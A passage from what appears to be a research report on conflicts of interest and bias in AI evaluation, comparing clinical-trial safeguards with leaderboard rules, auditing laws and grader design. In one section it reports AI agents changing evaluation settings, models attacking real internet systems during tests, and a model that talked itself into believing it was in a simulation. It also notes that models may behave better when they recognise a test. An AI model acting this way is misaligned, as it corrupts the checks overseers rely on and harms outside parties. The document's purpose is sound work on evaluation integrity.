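Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it entered on the leaderboard. The experimental version it entered ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned that version to appeal to human voters, and the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model, and new votes for the experimental version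 would not have corrected that mistake.

LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, had already limited it to publicly available models in March 2024. That rule kept private variants off the public list, which also hid their scores. The table compares the paper's main recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
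|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retraction | Developers see the results of unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
| Show models to users according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |
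| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

Arena also made changes that are not in the table. If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test. Arena also now shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when a difference of four places may mean nothing.

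A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is stricter about what counts as publicly available but still allows private variants. The new rules therefore work well against developers releasing a different model from the one they tested, but less well against developers picking the luckiest of many variants, because readers still can't see how many were tried. Readers need that number to correct the score, as in the example of the five graders.

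### Who selects the human raters

AI companies often hire raters through other firms. Anthropic uses data work platforms to find people who compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from its models. Its system cards describe standards for these workers' pay and conditions, but not how the platforms select them.

Some suppliers use AI to screen applicants. Mercor and micro1, which recruit experts for AI companies, both advertise AI interviewers for this purpose. An AI model may therefore affect who becomes a rater, although it may not be the model those raters later judge and may come from a different developer.

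As with written applications, AI screening would bias an evaluation only if successful applicants rated answers differently from rejected ones. An interview about someone's medical or legal knowledge may also give a model less opportunity than a cover letter to favour its own style. A developer could test for bias by paying a random sample of rejected applicants to rate the same answers as the successful applicants. If the two groups were equally competent and gave similar ratings, the choice of interviewer would have little effect on the evaluation.

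### How often it happens, and whether it changes a decision

OpenAI reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. Anthropic's models attacked real systems on the internet while under evaluation. The earliest incident was in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

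You can't tell how common incidents are from a count of known ones without estimating how many go undetected. If a company finds three incidents, there were probably three or four in total if its monitoring catches 90% of them, but about 60 if it catches 5%. The companies that look hardest and publish most will appear to have the most problems. To estimate how much its monitoring misses, a company could plant known cases in its records and count how many the monitoring finds.

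Even a confirmed influence on a score may not have changed the developer's decision. If Opus 4.6 had introduced an error that shifted its results on the research tasks by a few points, Anthropic's ruling on automated research would probably have been the same, because it rested mainly on the staff's judgement. On a test where the model was just below a threshold, a much smaller error could have changed the decision. To find out, someone would have to rerun the evaluation with software the model had not touched and ask whether the new score would have led to a different decision. For Chatbot Arena, they would need the scores of all 27 of Meta's variants, and would need to know which one Meta would have released without those scores.

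## Which trial safeguards carry over to AI evaluation

A safeguard from clinical trials is worth copying if it reduced bias there and the reason it worked also applies to evaluating language models. The table applies this test to seven safeguards. The verdicts are partly judgement, because researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these safeguards in AI evaluations.

| Safeguard | Did it reduce bias in trials? | What made it work | Does that hold for AI? | Verdict |
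|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with full reporting | Probably, if on time | The plan predates the results, and someone compares the two | Only if the developer can't run the test privately first | Carries over with an outside record of every run |
| Blinding | Yes when two assessors judged the same patients, unclear otherwise | The assessor can't tell who got which treatment | Often not, because a model's style shows | Worth doing, but expect a small effect |
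| Appointment by someone else | Untested in drug trials, large effect in pollution audits | Evaluators don't need to please the party they judge | It could, for both developers and models | The most promising, but not yet routine |
| Central adjudication | Little on average | The committee is more accurate or less biased than the sites | Often, if people are the adjudicators | Carries over for people, much less for extra models |
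| Independent analysis | Probably | The analyst has the plan and the raw data | Yes, if the developer shares them | Carries over, at a lower cost |
| Fixed test schedule | Yes, by calculation | The product stays the same and every look counts | No | Replace with one final test on new cases |
| Disclosure of interests | No good evidence | Readers correct for what they learn | Doubtful | Useful only alongside other safeguards |

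### Registering a test that takes an hour

Cheating on registration is hard in medicine because a trial needs an ethics committee, hospitals and often hundreds of patients, which makes it hard to hide. Late-stage trials are also too expensive for a company to run 20 in secret and register the best one. But an AI developer can run a benchmark on its own machines as often as it likes, then register a plan it already knows will succeed.

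If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 1,000 private runs will be 3.2 points too high on average. A developer who also tries different prompts and scoring rules can gain more.

Researchers can get around this by registering a test for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 existing models on two tasks, with 11 configurations each. It then registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. Six later models qualified. The first, Grok 4.20, was used for the confirmatory test, and the other five were used to check whether the result lasted.

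Outside researchers could not have tried the protocol on those models before registering it, but the models' developers could have, because they had access earlier. The method therefore makes outside research more credible, but not a developer's tests of its own model. For those tests, someone else has to hold the test cases and run the test, so that each run leaves a record the developer can't delete.

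A weaker remedy is for the developer to commit in advance to how it will interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. At minimum, the developer must state which results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered these interpretations beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

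Such a commitment would have helped with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The company could have fixed in advance how many "yes" answers would trigger stricter rules and whether it would follow up with people whose answers seemed inconsistent.

AI research has been slow to adopt registration. In October 2025, *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that the field's conferences and journals did not require it. The paper argued that they should, though it acknowledged that registration can make projects longer and more stressful. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that conferences and journals encourage or require registration, and at least ask authors who haven't registered a study to justify not doing so. Under this proposal, reviewers would also ask how many configurations the researchers tested.

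Plans for AI studies may change far more often than trial plans. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) registered its evaluation rules before running the evaluations, then logged 147 amendments. It also stopped and reworked four defective runs and kept every negative result. A plan with 147 amendments restrains researchers only if readers can see which changes came after the results. A program can record the time of every edit with almost no effort, so AI researchers have less excuse than trial authors for undisclosed changes.

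None of these proposals requires an outside evaluator. The researchers or developers run the tests and pay for them, and a third party at most keeps a copy of the plan.

### Standard records and independent analysis

Lundh and colleagues found that independent analysis is rare in trials that companies run. It should be easier in AI, because a model's answers are computer files that a second team can score again without collecting new data.

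To repeat an evaluation, a second team needs to know how the first one ran it. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results, has fields for the prompt, the model's settings and whether the developer or someone else ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined such records with descriptions of the benchmarks, covering 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Among results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

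For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings may explain many of these differences, but readers can't check that if the settings aren't reported.

A complete record of one run doesn't show how many other runs there were. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left commitments made before a test to registration systems, so their cards are most useful alongside registration. The cards can show who ran an evaluation, but they don't give anyone the power to appoint or pay an evaluator.

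### Hiding the author and the purpose

A model's style can identify it even when its name is hidden, much as side effects can reveal who is taking a drug. This is probably why hiding names did little to reduce self-preference in the medical study. Hiding names takes no extra work, though, and still prevents the bias that comes from a label such as "your own selection".

A developer could go further and have another program rewrite every answer in the same style. But the rewriting might correct mistakes or add new ones, and the graders would no longer be judging what the model wrote. It would be safer to test the rewriting on answers that people have already scored.

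Hiding what the scores are for may help more than hiding names. The Claude judges tested by Lynch and colleagues made far fewer errors when the prompt did not mention a use for their labels. Trials have no close equivalent, because an outcome assessor knows the scores will help decide the drug's future. Hiding the purpose fails if the grader is an agent that can find it in the developer's files.

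### Graders that make the same mistakes

The independence standard for checking safety-critical software requires the checker's organisation to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer's. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still miss the same errors because they use the same AI model. Even models from different companies often learn from much of the same public data.

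Ghanem proposes measuring independence instead of inferring it from who employs whom. For each task, let *b* be the chance that one model makes a mistake and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The average chance that a mistake gets through is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance at the end is positive if the checker tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the first model makes them.

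Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The model makes mistakes on 2% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% on average. The checker misses 5% of mistakes on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, or 20% on average. If the two rates were unrelated, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected mistake. The actual figure is 3.2%, because most of the mistakes are on hard tasks, where the checker is weakest. Dividing 3.2 by 2 gives a ratio of 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker misses this model's mistakes no more often than anyone else's.

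The ratio is simple to estimate if someone collects mistakes from the evaluated model and from other sources, then compares how often the checker misses each kind. Ghanem's paper is mostly argument and doesn't measure the ratio, but it cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models make more correlated errors. People's errors aren't fully independent either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

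Correlated errors limit what a panel of graders can achieve. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent graders. Eleven graders are therefore equivalent to 5.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, but only 1.8 at a correlation of 0.5, where even a much larger panel can't exceed two. A panel can still be slightly better than its best member, as Teja and colleagues found with 11 open models.

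People who review a sample of answers may help more in AI evaluation than central committees helped in trials, because many of those committees were checking blinded doctors, whereas a model that grades text in its own style is more like an unblinded doctor. The sample has to include answers that no grader flagged.

### A product that changes between tests

The statistical correction for repeated looks at trial data assumes that the drug stays the same. An AI developer usually retrains the model after a disappointing test, so the fifth test is of a different model, changed in response to the first four. Limiting the number of tests or using a stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem.

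Keeping a final set of cases out of development does help. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system for generating personalised content, treated previously examined cases as useful only for diagnosis. Before the formal test, it fixed the dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping conditions. It also limited the number of changes to the system and kept all failed attempts. Once cases in the formal dataset had been seen, they could not be used to tune a later version and then presented again as independent confirmation.

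The team set these rules itself, and its account doesn't mention anyone outside the team enforcing them. Under these rules, a developer who retrains a model after the final test needs a new set of cases.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Appointing evaluators independently has the best experimental support of the seven safeguards, although the evidence comes from factories in Gujarat. Researchers there assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had their readings rechecked. The new rules for auditing AI companies mostly let the companies choose their own auditors.

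| Rule | Status | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Protection of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No financial interest in each other, and no payment tied to the findings |
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The company | The company | "Independent", but without a definition |
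| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The developer | Normally the developer | The evaluator must be independent and qualified |

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, signed in July 2026, covers developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires them to hire an auditor every year and publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. The auditor must describe any conflicts of interest and how it manages them.

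Illinois's ban on tying auditors' pay to their findings removes one incentive to be lenient. Auditors still have another, because the developer chooses an auditor each year and can replace one who reported bad news. The law also doesn't require anyone to recheck the audits. But Illinois will already be charging all large developers a share of the state agency's administrative costs. Legislators could extend that fund to pay auditors and have the agency assign them.

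The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and had adequate internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer's test scores are right, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a plan that relies on easy tests. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid copying, which could make it hard to rescore the model's answers. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

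The White House accord is less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

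In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before there are any standards to audit against. The companies said only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

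Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a company's safeguards and then audit them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements. The criticism still seems fair, because two companies could both comply with the accord with audits of very different quality.

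The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on testing the model itself. Developers who sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluator, and is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is closer to the arrangement in Gujarat, but it is a power for particular cases rather than a routine step before release.

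The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that few organisations can evaluate a leading model well, and a poorly qualified auditor would be no use even if it were independent. A public body could address this by picking at random from a short list of qualified firms and letting the developer object to a firm with a conflict of interest. Even if the list had only three firms, none could win more work by being lenient.

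### What disclosure leaves out

Some companies sell training data to AI developers and also publish rankings of those developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and Cohere, and proposes that such companies publish a "Financial Incentive Statement".

The article also includes a simulation in which this double role causes bias without any bad faith. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the staff of two data companies. Each answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' responses to 805 new requests. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39% when Claude judged. This 12-point gap may not apply to human raters.

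With a disclosure statement, readers would have known which result to suspect, but not whether to subtract two points or 12. Readers may not subtract anything, since even the volunteers in Montreal barely adjusted for an informed sponsor.

In AI evaluation, the nearest equivalent to an investigator declaring shareholdings is for the developer to state which models wrote the test cases, graded the answers and repaired the software, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. Disclosure can't replace independent checks, but it lets others run them, for example by having an unrelated grader score the same answers.

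### An example with a model that proposes tests and graders

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its customer-service model handles refund requests correctly. The model may propose test cases and graders, but people and random draws limit how much its proposals affect the result. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | What the model may do | What it can't control | Hours of human work |
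|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, log and software | Suggest repairs to the scoring software | People fix the plan, approve repairs and review the log | 40 |
| Main test cases | Nothing | A program draws 600 real requests at random | 30 |
| Extra test cases | Propose 4,000 | A program draws 400 of them | 0 |
| Graders | Propose 12 | People test them, and a program draws three for each answer | 33 |
| Final check | Nothing | A program draws 120 answers, which an outside firm checks | 30 |

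Before the test, the developer's staff write down which version of the model they will test, how they will measure success and what result would justify release. They send this plan to an outside firm that a public body has picked at random from a list and pays from fees collected from all developers. None of the rules in the previous table sets up such a body, so for now the developer would have to choose and pay the firm.

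The release decision depends only on the 600 real requests, which staff have stripped of personal details. The developer uses the model's own cases to find problems that real customers rarely trigger, and reports those results separately. Drawing 400 of these cases at random prevents the model from choosing which ones are used, but it wouldn't help if all 4,000 were easy.

Each proposed grader is a judge model with a rubric. To test the graders, people score 200 answers: 100 correct ones, 50 with the evaluated model's mistakes and 50 with mistakes from other sources. If a grader misses 50% of the model's mistakes but only 20% of the others, it misses the model's mistakes 2.5 times as often, so the staff reject it. With only 50 mistakes of each kind, the test would not reliably detect a grader that misses the model's mistakes 1.3 times as often. Three graders score each answer, and the majority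 verdict counts. The three come from different companies, none of them the model's developer.

The program bases its random draws on a number, such as a lottery result, that becomes public only after the model has finished its proposals. Otherwise someone could repeat the draw until it produced a convenient set. The graders don't see the model's name, the other graders' verdicts, the pass mark or what the scores are for.

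The outside firm keeps a log that the developer can add to but not edit. It contains the plan and every change to it, all proposals (including rejected ones), the random number, and every run, answer and verdict. The test runs on a computer that the model can't modify. If the model suggests a fix for the scoring software, staff apply it to passes as well as failures and log the scores before and after.

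Suppose the graders pass 540 of the 600 answers to real requests (90%) and 380 of the 400 answers to the model's own cases (95%). The 5-point gap is about three times its standard error, so the model's cases were probably easier. If the developer had pooled the two sets, the score would have been 92%.

The outside firm then checks 90 of the 540 passes and 30 of the 60 failures, and finds that three of the checked passes were wrong and six of the checked failures were right. Each checked pass stands for six answers and each checked failure for two, so the corrected number of successes is 540 − 18 + 12 = 534, or 89%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The pass mark has to be in the plan because this result would allow the developer to release the model if the whole interval had to be above 80%, but not if it had to be above 90%.

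The human work takes about 133 hours, which costs about $10,700 at $80 an hour. If each answer costs 20 cents and each verdict 5 cents, the model and graders add only $350. Checking 330 answers instead of 120 would cost another $4,200 and narrow the interval to between 86% and 92%. The developer would have to decide on the larger sample beforehand, because adding checks only after a disappointing result is another way of letting the results determine when to stop.

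These safeguards don't fully protect against a model that behaves better than usual when it recognises a test. Using real requests makes the test harder to recognise, but the outside firm would also need to check some conversations with actual customers after release.

A developer that retrains the model needs 600 new requests and another outside check, but can reuse the test of the graders. Formally testing each further version costs about $8,400, so testing 20 would cost about $170,000. Developers would probably use cheap internal tests during development and pay for the full procedure only for a version they hope to release.
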